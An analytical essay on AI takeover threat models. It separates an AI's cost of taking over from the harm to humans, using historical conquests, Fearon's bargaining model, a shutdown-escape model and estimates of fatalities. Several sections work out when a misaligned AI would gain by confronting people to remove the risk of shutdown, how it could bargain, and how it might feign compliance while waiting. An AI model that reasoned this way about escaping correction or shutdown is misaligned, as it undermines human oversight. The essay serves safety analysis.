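# Cheap for the AI or Safe for Humans: Two Separate Claims about AI Takeover

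## Two separate claims about an AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over human civilisation, against the intentions of the people who built them. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how likely it is, and they disagree at least as much about what it would mean for the people alive at the time. Some expect everyone to die. Others expect most people to live on, with no say in what happens next. Two claims keep turning up in these arguments:

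- A takeover would cost the AI little.
- A takeover would spare people.

Whether a takeover would be easy for the AI is a separate question from whether it would be safe for humans. An AI that could easily defeat every army might then build over all the farmland. Another might have to fight for ten years but leave the survivors alone afterwards. The two claims are easy to confuse because both suggest that the takeover would go smoothly.

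The two claims use different standards. How much the AI loses in a takeover depends on its own values, meaning whatever its training has left it pursuing, while how much people are harmed depends on ours. Human deaths are a loss to the AI only if it cares about the people or loses something else when they die, such as the labor that keeps its power stations running.

A little notation makes this exact. Write D for the number of people who die while the AI is taking over, w for the weight the AI gives to each death, L(D) for what it loses in practice through those deaths, and K for all its other losses, such as wrecked data centres. Its cost is then

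C = K + wD + L(D).

If an AI gives human lives no weight and needs nobody's labour, w and L(D) are both zero, so its cost is K whether D is zero or eight billion. L(D) can even be negative, since killing people prevents them from sabotaging power lines.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI | An AI whose aims go seriously against what its developers intended | A research model that wants computing power for ends of its own |
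| Takeover | Misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over civilisation, other than by deals with humans that they largely keep | The AIs that run the factories and weapons stop taking orders, and nobody can make them |
| Conflict cost | What the AI itself loses, by its own values, in taking over by force or coercion | A war burns down half the data centres it wanted to use |
| Harm to humans | The deaths, suffering and lost freedom that a takeover causes, whether or not the AI minds them | An epidemic kills a million people for whom the AI had no use |
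| Cost of sparing | What the AI gives up, once in power, by keeping people alive | It builds its factories a few weeks later, so that people have somewhere to live |
| Extinction | No human being is left alive | The last survivors die in their shelter |
| Disempowerment | Humanity permanently loses real influence over its future, whether or not people survive | Eight billion people live in comfort and can never again change a decision that matters |

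The definition of takeover follows Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a short and openly speculative piece from an AI safety research group. The definition excludes AIs that a group of humans controls, so a general who seizes a country with obedient machines doesn't count. It also excludes power that AIs gain by trade. If people give an AI a share of the world's computing power in return for its work, and the AI mostly keeps its side of the bargain, that isn't a takeover.

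Conflict cost does not include the chance of failure. An AI might expect to lose nothing in a successful takeover and still hold back because it thinks there is an even chance that people would catch it and shut it down. Better hiding would lower that risk without making a war any less destructive, so it helps to keep the two separate. Conflict cost matters to forecasters mainly because both sides could gain from a settlement when a fight would be destructive.

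"Cheap for the AI" can also refer to either the conflict cost or the cost of sparing. The cost of sparing arises after the AI has won, when it may want to build power plants, factories and computers rapidly, on a scale that could make Earth unlivable. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive through such an industrial expansion would probably delay it by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even with so low a cost, the AI would need a motive to spare people, which could come from its own concern for them or from somebody else's payment. Redwood Research expects that without such a motive everybody would die, most likely as a by-product of the building.

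Extinction is a stricter standard than people tend to assume. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction. Human populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that destroyed every major institution would still need some other way to reach the survivors. Even if the survivors were too few to reproduce, the species would not be extinct until the last of them died.

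Forecasters also differ on what counts as death or extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki use a biological test, under which humanity is extinct once no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Redwood Research counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their mind without consent into somebody very different, and as alive if they agree to have their brain scanned and continue as software. If everybody on Earth chose to do that, humanity would be extinct under the biological test but not under Redwood Research's. Redwood Research also counts only deaths that result from the takeover and occur within 300 years of it.

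Permanence is the hard part of disempowerment to establish. A takeover removes human influence more or less by definition while it lasts, but whether people could ever win it back is a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence that no realistic means of restoring it remain. A long loss of influence is not enough. They also describe a slow route to disempowerment without a takeover, in which institutions delegate one decision after another to automated systems until people hold only formal authority. A takeover can also disempower people without killing anyone.

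### Four human cases

The cost to the side that tries to seize control can be low or high, and so can the harm to the people who live in the place. Human history has examples of all four combinations.

| | Low harm | High harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low cost** | Portugal, April 1974. The coup took 19 hours and at least five people died. | Chatham Islands, 1835. The invaders met almost no resistance. They killed about 300 Moriori, and 1,561 had died by 1863. |
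| **High cost** | Falkland Islands, 1982. Argentina lost 649 dead and the war. Three islanders died, out of about 1,820. | German–Soviet war, 1941–45. Germany lost millions of soldiers and the war. More than twenty million Soviet people died. |

The Chatham Islands lie east of New Zealand and are home to the Moriori, who had outlawed war many generations earlier. In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes sailed there. According to Te Tari Whakatau, the New Zealand government office that handles treaty settlements, they had heard that the islands were attractive and believed the Moriori would offer little resistance. Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, describes a council of 1,000 Moriori men. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders held that the law of peace was a sacred covenant, and their view prevailed,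 so the Moriori offered little resistance.

The invaders then killed about 300 people, roughly a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders later recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, and Te Ara lists 101 people still alive in 1862. About four-fifths of the deaths came after the first killings. European diseases caused many of them, and some of those people might have died without any invasion. Even so, anyone who judged the conquest by its opening attack would have missed most of the harm.

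The 1974 coup in Lisbon was just as easy for the winners. Pimentel (2024), in *O 25 de Abril de 1974 e a PIDE/DGS*, follows the army officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, from their first radio signal at 22:55 on 24 April to the prime minister's surrender at about 18:00 the next day. It nearly went differently. A brigadier loyal to the government ordered his men to fire on one of the rebel captains, but first a junior officer and then a tank gunner refused. A frigate on the Tagus was ordered to shell the rebel column, and its crew also refused. The losing side did most of the killing. That evening the secret police fired on a crowd outside their headquarters, hit 45 people and killed four. Soldiers later shot a police employee who had panicked and run.

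For a sense of what "costly" meant to that same army, Pimentel cites an official count of 8,290 military dead in Portugal's African wars up to 1974, years in which defence took about a third of the state budget on average. (The low harm in the table is for Portugal itself. Some of the colonies had a much worse time after the coup.)

The ease of the takeover explains very little of the difference between these two cases, since in both places the people who could have fought mostly did not. The difference came from what the winners wanted afterwards. The officers wanted a different government, while the invaders of the Chathams wanted the land and the labour of the people on it.

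The Falklands War is a less clear-cut example. Argentina seized the islands in April 1982 and Britain took them back in June. Imperial War Museums' *A short history of the Falklands War* gives the dead as 649 Argentines, 255 Britons and three islanders. History of War's *The Falklands War 1982* puts the population at 1,820, so about one islander in 600 died. Hansard (1982) lists the three as Susan Whitley, Doreen Bonner and Mary Goodwin. Argentine forces did not kill them. MercoPress (2022) attributes their deaths to a computer fault on a Royal Navy frigate that was shelling Argentine positions near the town.

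Harm in the Falklands was low only if one counts the islanders and leaves out the soldiers. That is a fair way to describe a war between two states, but not an AI takeover, where everyone who died resisting would be human and would count. Argentina's losses are also hard to classify. Nearly all of them came when Britain fought to retake the islands, so they partly reflect a failed takeover and not just what a successful one required. The same is true of Germany's losses in the Soviet Union.

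### How far the comparison goes

The four cases are enough to show that the cost of a conquest doesn't determine its harm, in either direction. They don't show how often the two go together, because they were chosen to fill a table, and the table would look the same if nine in ten conquests were either cheap and mild or expensive and terrible.

These cases are a poor guide to AI for other reasons as well. The attackers all needed breathable air and working farms, so none of them had plans that would have made the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. The invaders of the Chathams also kept their captives alive partly for their labour, which an AI with enough robots would not need.

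None of these attackers held effectively all power over civilisation, so outside governments could still help the victims. After a complete AI takeover, there would be no other government on Earth to do so. A British fleet came for the islanders. On the Chathams, a resident magistrate acting for a government the invaders did not control proclaimed the release of the Moriori in 1863. This help was late and partial, as a court awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to Māori in 1870. Many people wrongly thought the Moriori were extinct when Tommy Solomon died in 1933. Te Tari Whakatau gives the tribe's registered membership as 872 adults and 860 children. In the terms above, the Moriori suffered enormous loss of life and more than a century with little influence over their own islands, but they did not go extinct, and their loss of influence was not wholly permanent.

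### Four questions for any argument

1. **Cost to whom?** "A war would be a disaster for everyone" adds together the losses of two parties who may value nothing in common. The useful figure is the AI's own loss by its own values, and the writer should explain why those values would register the damage.

2. **Harm by what route?** Redwood Research separates killing that helps the AI to win or keep power, deaths from industrial expansion, and an AI that actively wants people dead or changed beyond recognition. A good argument that the AI would not need to kill anyone in order to win leaves the other two routes open.

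3. **What links the cost to the harm?** There has to be a premise that connects them, and it could point either way. An AI might kill a great many people because that makes victory surer, or it might hold back because it needs human allies for a while. Redwood Research considers both plausible. If a writer offers no such premise, the low cost of a takeover supports no conclusion about survival.

4. **Which outcome is the forecast about?** Redwood Research guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation and carries about a 25 per cent chance of extinction, and expects disempowerment even if people survive. Somebody who quotes only the extinction figure can make this view sound fairly hopeful, and somebody who quotes only the disempowerment can make it sound hopeless.

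## How to work out what takeover would cost the AI

We can estimate an AI's conflict cost by comparing winning the world in a fight with receiving it as a gift. The idea comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) pointed out that both sides in a war would have done better to reach the same final settlement without fighting. This is true even for a winner who thinks the war was well worth it.

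### The AI's losses

The most obvious loss is equipment, since a war could wreck data centres, power stations and chip factories that the AI wanted for itself. A burnt-out hospital would count as a loss to the AI only if it had a use for the building or cared about the patients. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, imagines somebody who wants a flourishing kingdom but can only get it by destroying it with nuclear weapons. That person might refuse even if they had no objection to killing, because the ruins aren't worth much.

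Fighting also takes time, and the more patient the AI is, the less it loses from the delay. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of reward that arrives a period later. If an AI values next year's output at 99 per cent of this year's, a war that delays everything by five years loses it 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent of the prize. At 99.99 per cent, the loss is about 0.05 per cent.

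An AI that attempts a takeover may lose people's labour, because they are dead, in hiding or on strike. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) includes this loss in a model of bargaining between humans and an AI. Suppose an AI could produce 80 per cent of its full output without human help, so that it would lose 20 per cent if people stopped cooperating. If it also lost a further 5 per cent to the conflict itself, an AI with no concern for people would give up at most 25 per cent of all resources to keep the peace.

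An AI that did every job better than people could still lose something by taking over. Its computing power would be limited, and whatever it used for mining would not be available for work that only it could do, so it might gain by leaving the mines to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, think it may keep people valuable to AIs long after AIs have become more capable than people. Mohseni objects that comparative advantage shows only that human work adds something, and the amount could be very small.

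The loss of human labour is also easy to overstate, because an AI might go on using people after conquering them. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an all-powerful AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants the zinc that people produce. If it takes everything at once, people have less reason to produce more, and it may destroy some of their ability to do so. Suppose it could take either 100 tonnes this year and 10 in every later year, or 40 tonnes every year. By Thompson's formula, taking 40 every year is better for any AI with a yearly discount factor above two-thirds.

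This is a good reason for an AI not to plunder people but a poor reason not to conquer them, because Thompson's AI has already won when it chooses whether to plunder. Lost labour belongs in the conflict cost only to the extent that the takeover itself kills workers or drives them away. An AI that captured the mines with the miners still at work would lose little.

Other AIs and governments may retaliate against an AI that attempts a takeover. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, expects the AI to lose a lot this way, because everyone whose plans a violent takeover would upset has a reason to resist it, including AIs that care nothing for humans. Carlsmith notes that an AI that needs help from AIs with different aims will also probably end up with less of the world for itself.

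The calculation has to include retaliation in two places. The possibility that a missile strike defeats the AI lowers its chance of winning. If the strike instead destroys a tenth of the AI's computers without stopping it, that damage is part of the conflict cost.

Finally, the AI may be averse to what it would have to do to take over. Carlsmith calls this inhibition, and it could be a reluctance to lie or kill that the AI learned in training.

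These losses only mean something next to the value of winning. An AI that loses 100 data centres in a war over 1,000 has paid a tenth of the prize. If victory would let it build 100,000, the same 100 come to a thousandth. Fearon makes the point from the other end: when two states have little to gain from beating each other, the cost of war is large in these terms even if neither expects much damage. (The balance also shifts as AI grows more capable, mostly in the AI's favour.)

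### The bargaining model

Fearon wanted to know why rational governments ever fight, given that both could save the cost of the war by agreeing on its likely result in advance. The model has two sides, which here are an AI and humanity. Everything in dispute is worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability w, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs the AI a and humans h, each as a share of the prize, and each side pays whether it wins or loses. (In the previous section w stood for the weight that an AI gives to each death. From here on it is the chance of winning.)

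1. The AI gets 1 with probability w and 0 otherwise, and it pays a in either case. Fighting is therefore worth w − a to it on average, and it accepts any peaceful share of at least w − a.
2. Humans win with probability 1 − w and pay h, so fighting is worth 1 − w − h to them. They accept any deal that leaves them at least that much, which means leaving the AI at most w + h.
3. Since a and h are both above zero, w − a is below w + h. Both sides prefer every division between those two points to war. This is the bargaining range, and it is a + h wide unless it runs into the end of the scale.
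4. Humans get whatever the AI does not. The most that a rational AI concedes is 1 − (w − a), or 1 − w + a.

In Fearon's example, two players have to divide $100. They can also fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. The AI won't accept less than 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 of the prize, and humans won't leave it more than 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. A deal therefore gives humans between 0.30 and 0.50.

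A much stronger AI might have w = 0.99 and a = 0.001. It will not accept less than 0.989, so humans get at most 0.011, whatever the war would cost them. Of that 0.011, the one per cent chance that the AI loses accounts for 0.010 and the conflict cost for only 0.001. (Whether people could live on about a hundredth of everything is another matter.)

The value of w already covers the risk that people shut the AI down, since an AI that loses gets nothing. It is easy to count this risk twice by also including it in a. For the AI with a 60 per cent chance of winning, this mistake would add 0.40 to a, raising it from 0.10 to 0.50. The most the AI would concede would then appear to rise from 0.50 to 0.90, making the AI look very easy to satisfy.

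Defeat could still be worse for the AI than ending up with nothing, for instance if people retrained it to work against its present aims. If that would be 0.20 worse for it than nothing, the right correction is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, which raises its greatest concession from 0.50 to 0.58.

#### What human losses do to the bargain

In the table, w stays at 0.60 and a at 0.10, and only h, humans' losses from the war, changes. The last column is the human share if the two sides split the gains from peace evenly.

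| Cost of war to humans (h) | Least humans accept | Most the AI concedes | Human share, even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The AI's greatest concession stays at 0.50 throughout, because it equals 1 − w + a, which does not depend on h. Human losses alone do not deter the AI, but they do weaken the humans' bargaining position, because humans will settle for less when they stand to lose more in a war. Mohseni proves a more general result, that greater human losses from conflict never raise the share humans agree to and can lower it.

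At h = 0.40, humans would rather hand over everything than fight. Thompson describes the same problem with punishing an AI for theft. The threat works only if punishing the AI is better for people than putting up with the theft. If it is worse, the AI expects no punishment and steals. A war that would be terrible for people could therefore reduce the AI's losses from a takeover, since people might surrender before it had to fight.

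Events that harm humans can also deter the AI if they hurt it too. If people could destroy the power grid that both sides depend on, a war would raise both a and h, and the AI would concede more because it would lose electricity itself. People could get the same concession with less suffering if they could cut off the data centres and keep the hospitals running.

#### The AI's taste for gambling

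Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, each side has a true chance of winning, and both know this chance exists even if they disagree about what it is. Second, the prize can be divided, or one side can compensate the other. Third, neither side is risk-seeking, so each likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing.

The assumption about gambling is reasonable for most governments, which want to keep the territory and power they have. It's much less obvious for an AI. The formula 1 − w + a is exact only for an AI that neither likes nor dislikes risk. Suppose the AI's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, so that the first tenth of the world matters to it far more than the last. With w = 0.60 and a = 0.10, a war is still worth 0.50 to it, but so is a guaranteed quarter of the world, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.50. It would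 therefore concede up to 0.75. If its satisfaction rises with the square of its share, it needs a share of about 0.71 to be as satisfied as it would be with war, so it would concede at most 0.29.

So if two AIs had the same army and the same expected damage, one could still be willing to give up more than twice as much for peace as the other. An estimate of how bad conflict would be for an AI will miss this difference if it is based only on hardware and weapons. Even when there are deals both sides would accept, they may fail to agree on one, for instance because neither trusts the other to keep to it.

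### The shutdown model

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) leaves out deals and compares only two options. An AI can keep working under people who might shut it down at any time, or it can permanently escape their control at a one-off cost C.

Time runs in steps. The AI earns one unit of reward for every step in which it operates and nothing after a shutdown. Its discount factor is γ, so a reward one step away is worth γ today. If it complies, people shut it down with probability p in each step. It survives any one step with probability 1 − p, and the expected value of complying is

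1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it confronts people straight away, it pays C and earns nothing in that step. After that it earns its reward forever with no risk, which comes to

−C + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = −C + γ / (1 − γ).

Confrontation is better for the AI when the second value is greater than the first. Solving for C gives the threshold

C* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

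The AI gains by confronting people if the cost is below the threshold C* and loses if it's above. With patience of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per step, freedom is worth 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 steps of reward and compliance is worth 1 / 0.0199 = 50.25, so C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. Running forever with no shutdown risk and no confrontation would be worth 100 steps, so the AI would give up almost half of that maximum to remove a 1 per cent risk per step.

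How extreme these numbers are depends on the length of a step, which can be any amount of time. If a step is a day, people have about a 97 per cent chance of shutting the AI down within a year. If a step is a year, the AI faces a modest risk and cares about rewards a century away.

Saklakov works out the threshold for three combinations of patience and risk, with risks of 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The other two rows below apply the same formula to lower risks.

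| Patience (γ) | Shutdown risk per step (p) | Threshold C*, in steps of reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.01 |
| 0.99 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 50% | −0.33 |

Where the threshold is negative, the AI wouldn't confront people even at zero cost, because it would lose a step's reward and gain too little in return. Saklakov argues that almost any misaligned AI has an incentive to remove the risk of shutdown. The formula supports this for very patient AIs, because the threshold grows without limit as γ approaches 1 if there is any risk of shutdown. For less patient AIs, the claim can fail, as the last row shows.

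#### Certain success

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always works. Suppose instead that it works with probability w and that people shut the AI down for good if it fails. Freedom is then worth 99w in the main example, and the threshold becomes 99w − 50.25. An AI with a 60 per cent chance of success would give up at most 9.15 steps to attempt a takeover, compared with 48.75 for an AI certain of success. If its chance were below about 51 per cent, it wouldn't try even if it had to give up nothing.

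The assumption also removes any reason for the AI to wait. If success is certain and the cost never changes, an AI that will ever confront people should do it at once. An AI that expected to become stronger might comply for years first, and its good behaviour during that time would not be evidence that it was content.

#### Where harm to people enters

For a misaligned AI, Saklakov takes C to consist of practical losses, such as resources spent and damage suffered in the conflict. For an aligned AI, whose values count harm to people as a loss, C is so large that confrontation is never worthwhile. The threshold does not otherwise depend on how many people the AI hurts.

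Many AIs could lie between those two. Suppose the AI with a threshold of 48.75 has practical losses of 10 steps and a plan that would kill a billion people. The AI would have to count the deaths as another 38.75 steps to be deterred, which is about 0.00000004 of a step per person. So a very slight concern for each human life would be enough to prevent this takeover.

Unfortunately, a slight concern for people might prevent only this version of takeover. If the AI found a plan that killed a thousand people but was otherwise no harder to carry out, the deaths would add about 0.00004 of a step and it would go ahead. Carlsmith argues more generally in a later essay that an AI with many routes to power can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. A slight concern for people is therefore more likely to prevent a massacre than a takeover.

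#### Would a fight follow?

Saklakov concludes that if the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, no stable peace is possible, because people who understand this will try to shut it down first. Fearon's argument is a reason to doubt that, because two sides can each expect a war to leave them better off than they are now and still both prefer some other arrangement to fighting.

The shutdown model allows one such arrangement, in which people cut the risk of shutdown from 1 per cent per step to 0.1 per cent. The threshold then falls from 48.75 to 8.01, so an AI for which a takeover would cost 20 steps would rather comply. People might have excellent reasons not to offer this, since they'd give up much of their ability to stop the AI. But it may be better than a war they expect to lose, and Saklakov's conclusion doesn't account for it.

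### Common errors

#### Counting human losses as costs to the AI

The choice of model can introduce this error into an argument. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a version of the bargaining model in which war destroys a share d of a common pot and the winner takes the rest. The AI's value for war is then w(1 − d), where w is its chance of winning, so in this version destruction deters the AI. With w at 0.60, an AI that expects war to destroy a tenth of the pot concedes up to 0.46, and one that expects it to destroy half concedes up to 0.70.

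That is right for power stations, which both sides want. But Goldstein lists both casualties and ruined infrastructure as costs of war, and anyone who includes human deaths in d assumes that the AI wants those people alive. It might, since Goldstein is writing about AIs with roughly human abilities, which could well need workers, but the assumption still needs its own argument.

This problem also arises among humans. One traditional explanation for war that Fearon mentions is that the leaders who order wars enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. An AI indifferent to people would be an extreme case of such a leader, with all of humanity suffering the harm.

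#### Treating a low cost as a motive

An AI that faces no risk of shutdown, and would earn the same whether or not it took over, has a threshold of −1. Even a takeover that cost nothing would leave it slightly worse off, so the AI needs something to gain from takeover even when the cost is low.

Carlsmith discusses a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose task is to make a single paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if the takeover has almost no downside for the AI and is certain to work. If the attempt had even a one per cent chance of ending with the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, leaving the world alone and keeping the paperclip would look better.

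A large loss of reward doesn't rule out a motive for takeover either. The AI in the main example would accept such a loss, giving up 48 steps of reward for its freedom.

#### Ignoring what compliance pays

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett describes an AI that wins the right to own its labour, sells its services and buys a huge number of paperclips without breaking any law. Barnett presents this as a reason to expect less violence. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, replied that Carlsmith's framework already covers this possibility. Carlsmith lists five things that decide whether an AI would try to take over: how much it values its best peaceful option, how much it values having power, how much it minds what it must do to gain power, its chance of success, and how bad failure would be for it. Lawful wealth belongs under the first, so an argument that covers only the other four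 is incomplete.

In the bargaining model, the AI compares w − a, which is what it expects to get from a war, with the share it already expects to get peacefully. An AI that expects 0.989 from a war has no reason to start one if it will get 0.995 peacefully. But if an AI currently gets 0.05, it has a strong reason to start a war even if it expects only 0.50 from it.

The shutdown model obscures this comparison because it gives the AI the same reward per step under human control as in freedom. Suppose the AI earns m under human control for every unit it would earn in freedom. The threshold in the main example becomes 99 − 50.25m. If people let the AI have only a tenth of what it could earn on its own, it would give up as much as 94 steps' worth of reward to escape. For the AI to have no reason to escape even if it had to give up nothing, people would have to give it nearly twice what it could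 earn in freedom, because they might shut it down at any moment and end the rewards.

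## How to work out what takeover would do to people

To estimate how badly a takeover would hurt people, we need to know what the AI would gain from each kind of harm, and how strongly it would have to want people alive before it gave up that gain.

It helps to measure, as shares of everything the AI could ever get, what it would gain by killing people and what it would give up to keep them alive. If killing people would bring it an extra thousandth, it will spare them only if it would give up more than a thousandth to keep them alive. An AI that would give up only a millionth cares about people a little, but would still kill them.

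Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on fatalities, gives the fullest set of estimates. He treats them as rough guesses, and nearly all of them are conditional on misaligned AIs having taken over.

### Killing to win or to keep power

An AI might kill people to improve its chance of taking over. Suppose its chance is 98 per cent if it leaves people alone and 99 per cent if it first releases an engineered virus. By leaving them alone, it would give up, on average, a hundredth of the resources it would control after a takeover. Greenblatt calls a motive to spare people large if the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources to act on it. Even a willingness to give up five thousandths would be too weak to stop this AI from releasing the virus.

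Killing people could also make the AI less likely to win, by driving away human allies or provoking a much stronger response. In a reply to readers, Greenblatt points to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AIs build up power gradually. Mass killing would have been risky for them at every early stage, and by the end it would have made almost no difference to their chances. It's also unclear how much an AI would gain by killing 90 per cent of people if killing 30 per cent had already brought down every government.

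Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI might not. He answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens, yet coups are still surprisingly bloodless. This weakens the objection a little, but even those rulers need soldiers who will obey them. An army of robots would have no one like the gunner and the frigate's crew who refused to fire in Lisbon.

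Another reader worried that an AI could trick governments into a nuclear war. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of all people, and that direct deaths would most likely be under a billion. That would be the worst event in history, but far from extinction.

After winning, an AI might kill the survivors so that they could not sabotage it or build a rival. Guarding them might be nearly as safe for the AI. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that an advanced AI society could provide several AI police officers for every living person, and that this would take few resources even compared with feeding and housing people. A weak motive to spare people could therefore be enough after the AI has won, even if it would not have been enough during the fighting.

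Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion does not wipe everyone out, an AI taking over would kill about 25 per cent of people on average to gain power, with a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction this way. He thinks this killing could take the lives of anywhere from almost nobody to most people.

### Failed attempts

An AI that tries to take over and fails can still kill a great many people. It doesn't know in advance that it will fail, so it needs as strong a motive not to try as an AI that would succeed.

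These deaths become more likely as the number of rogue AIs grows, because only one has to be in a position where mass killing would help. If each of ten rogue AIs independently has a 5 per cent chance of being in that position, there is about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one of them is.

An AI could also make such an attempt while it was too weak to succeed. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. But an AI that overrated its own abilities might try anyway.

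Forecasts that assume a takeover leave out some of the harm from failed attempts. Greenblatt counts deaths from failed attempts that precede a successful one. But if a rogue AI killed 500 million people with a virus and no AI ever took over, no estimate of deaths given takeover would include those deaths. He also points out that measures that don't prevent takeover in the long run could still save people from failed attempts.

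### Industrial expansion and the cost of sparing

An AI in full control might build so fast that its factories and power plants boil the oceans, or it might take living things apart for energy and materials. It would gain nothing from the deaths themselves, so preventing them would lose it only the time and resources needed to spare people.

Unlike losses from conflict, the loss from sparing people is the difference between two ways of using a world the AI already has. An AI might lose a tenth of the prize in a war, then have to give up only a billionth to keep the survivors alive. The tenth is gone whether or not the AI spares them, so losing it gives the AI no reason to choose either option.

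In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Nearly all of that gain would come from saving time. Christiano thought keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, and burning the biosphere for energy would add very little.

If the AI waits a month, a few distant galaxies move out of its reach because the universe is expanding. But this happens over billions of years, and a month is a tiny fraction of that time, since ten billion years is about 120 billion months.

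Greenblatt's figures from 2025 depend on what exactly the AI preserves:

| What the AI preserves | Likely delay | Share of all resources it could reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Under a year | Probably under a billionth |
| People's bodies, perhaps in shelters | Under a month | Well under a billionth |
| Uploaded minds, meaning brain scans that run as software | Long enough to scan everyone | About a trillionth, possibly less |

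Greenblatt and Christiano broadly agree, but this isn't much of a check, because both are guessing the length of the same delay.

The cost of sunlight is easier to verify. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and has to decide whether to leave a hole for Earth. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and lies about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight that reaches it is

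(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Keeping only the people would take far less. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, which is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), puts the needs of all of present civilisation at one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources.

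These figures measure the resources an AI would continually give up as a share of one solar system, while Greenblatt's mostly measure the loss from a one-off delay as a share of everything the AI could reach, so they can't meaningfully be added together. Yudkowsky concludes that the small size of the sacrifice doesn't settle what would happen to people, because an AI with no interest in them has no reason to give up even that much.

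#### Where a small motive falls short

The figure of a billionth applies only to a very patient AI. An AI that values next year's output at 99 per cent of this year's would lose 1 − 0.99^(1/12), or about 0.08 per cent of the prize, from a month's delay. That is more than 800,000 times a billionth. The same impatience would make it lose more from a long war, so here an AI with more to lose from conflict is also more dangerous to people afterwards. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI has less to gain from taking over and is more likely to accept a deal.

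Competition between AIs could make an AI lose even more by keeping people alive. A delay of a few days hardly matters to an AI in sole charge, but if two AIs are racing, those days could decide which of them gets most of the universe. An AI that would lose a tenth of everything by stopping to build shelters would need a motive a hundred million times stronger than if it would lose only a billionth. Christiano thought that conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover.

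An AI might also never get round to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at acting on their smallest priorities, even when doing so would take few resources.

Whether an AI that "cares a little" about people would spare them also depends on how much it would gain by killing them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, so it would leave our solar system alone. But another reader pointed out that a billionth of everything within reach could be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. This AI would kill everyone to gain that many stars.

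Greenblatt replied that he means an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources however rich it became. Some people's concern for others does work like this. The concern of the AI in the example doesn't grow with its wealth, but it would still be natural to say that it cares about people a little. Anyone who argues that slight concern is enough therefore has to specify that the amount the AI would give up grows with its wealth.

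### An active wish to harm

An AI might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them in particular. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, partly because he expects an AI that thought its aims through to settle on less specific ones. He also mentions threats, in which an AI harms people to pressure someone elsewhere who cares about them. These could lead to outcomes worse than death.

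People are not safe here just because sparing them would take few resources, since the AI would be giving up something it wants and not just a little time. Christiano argues that when so few resources are at stake, even a tiny preference decides the matter, whether it is for people to live or to die.

The preference doesn't have to be hostile. A reader of Greenblatt's notes described an AI that remakes Earth to be beautiful or free of cancer and leaves nobody alive on it. Greenblatt answered that the AI could do almost anything it liked to Earth and still keep people alive using few resources. This is a good answer if the AI's preference is about the planet, because it could move people elsewhere, but that doesn't help if the preference is about the people themselves.

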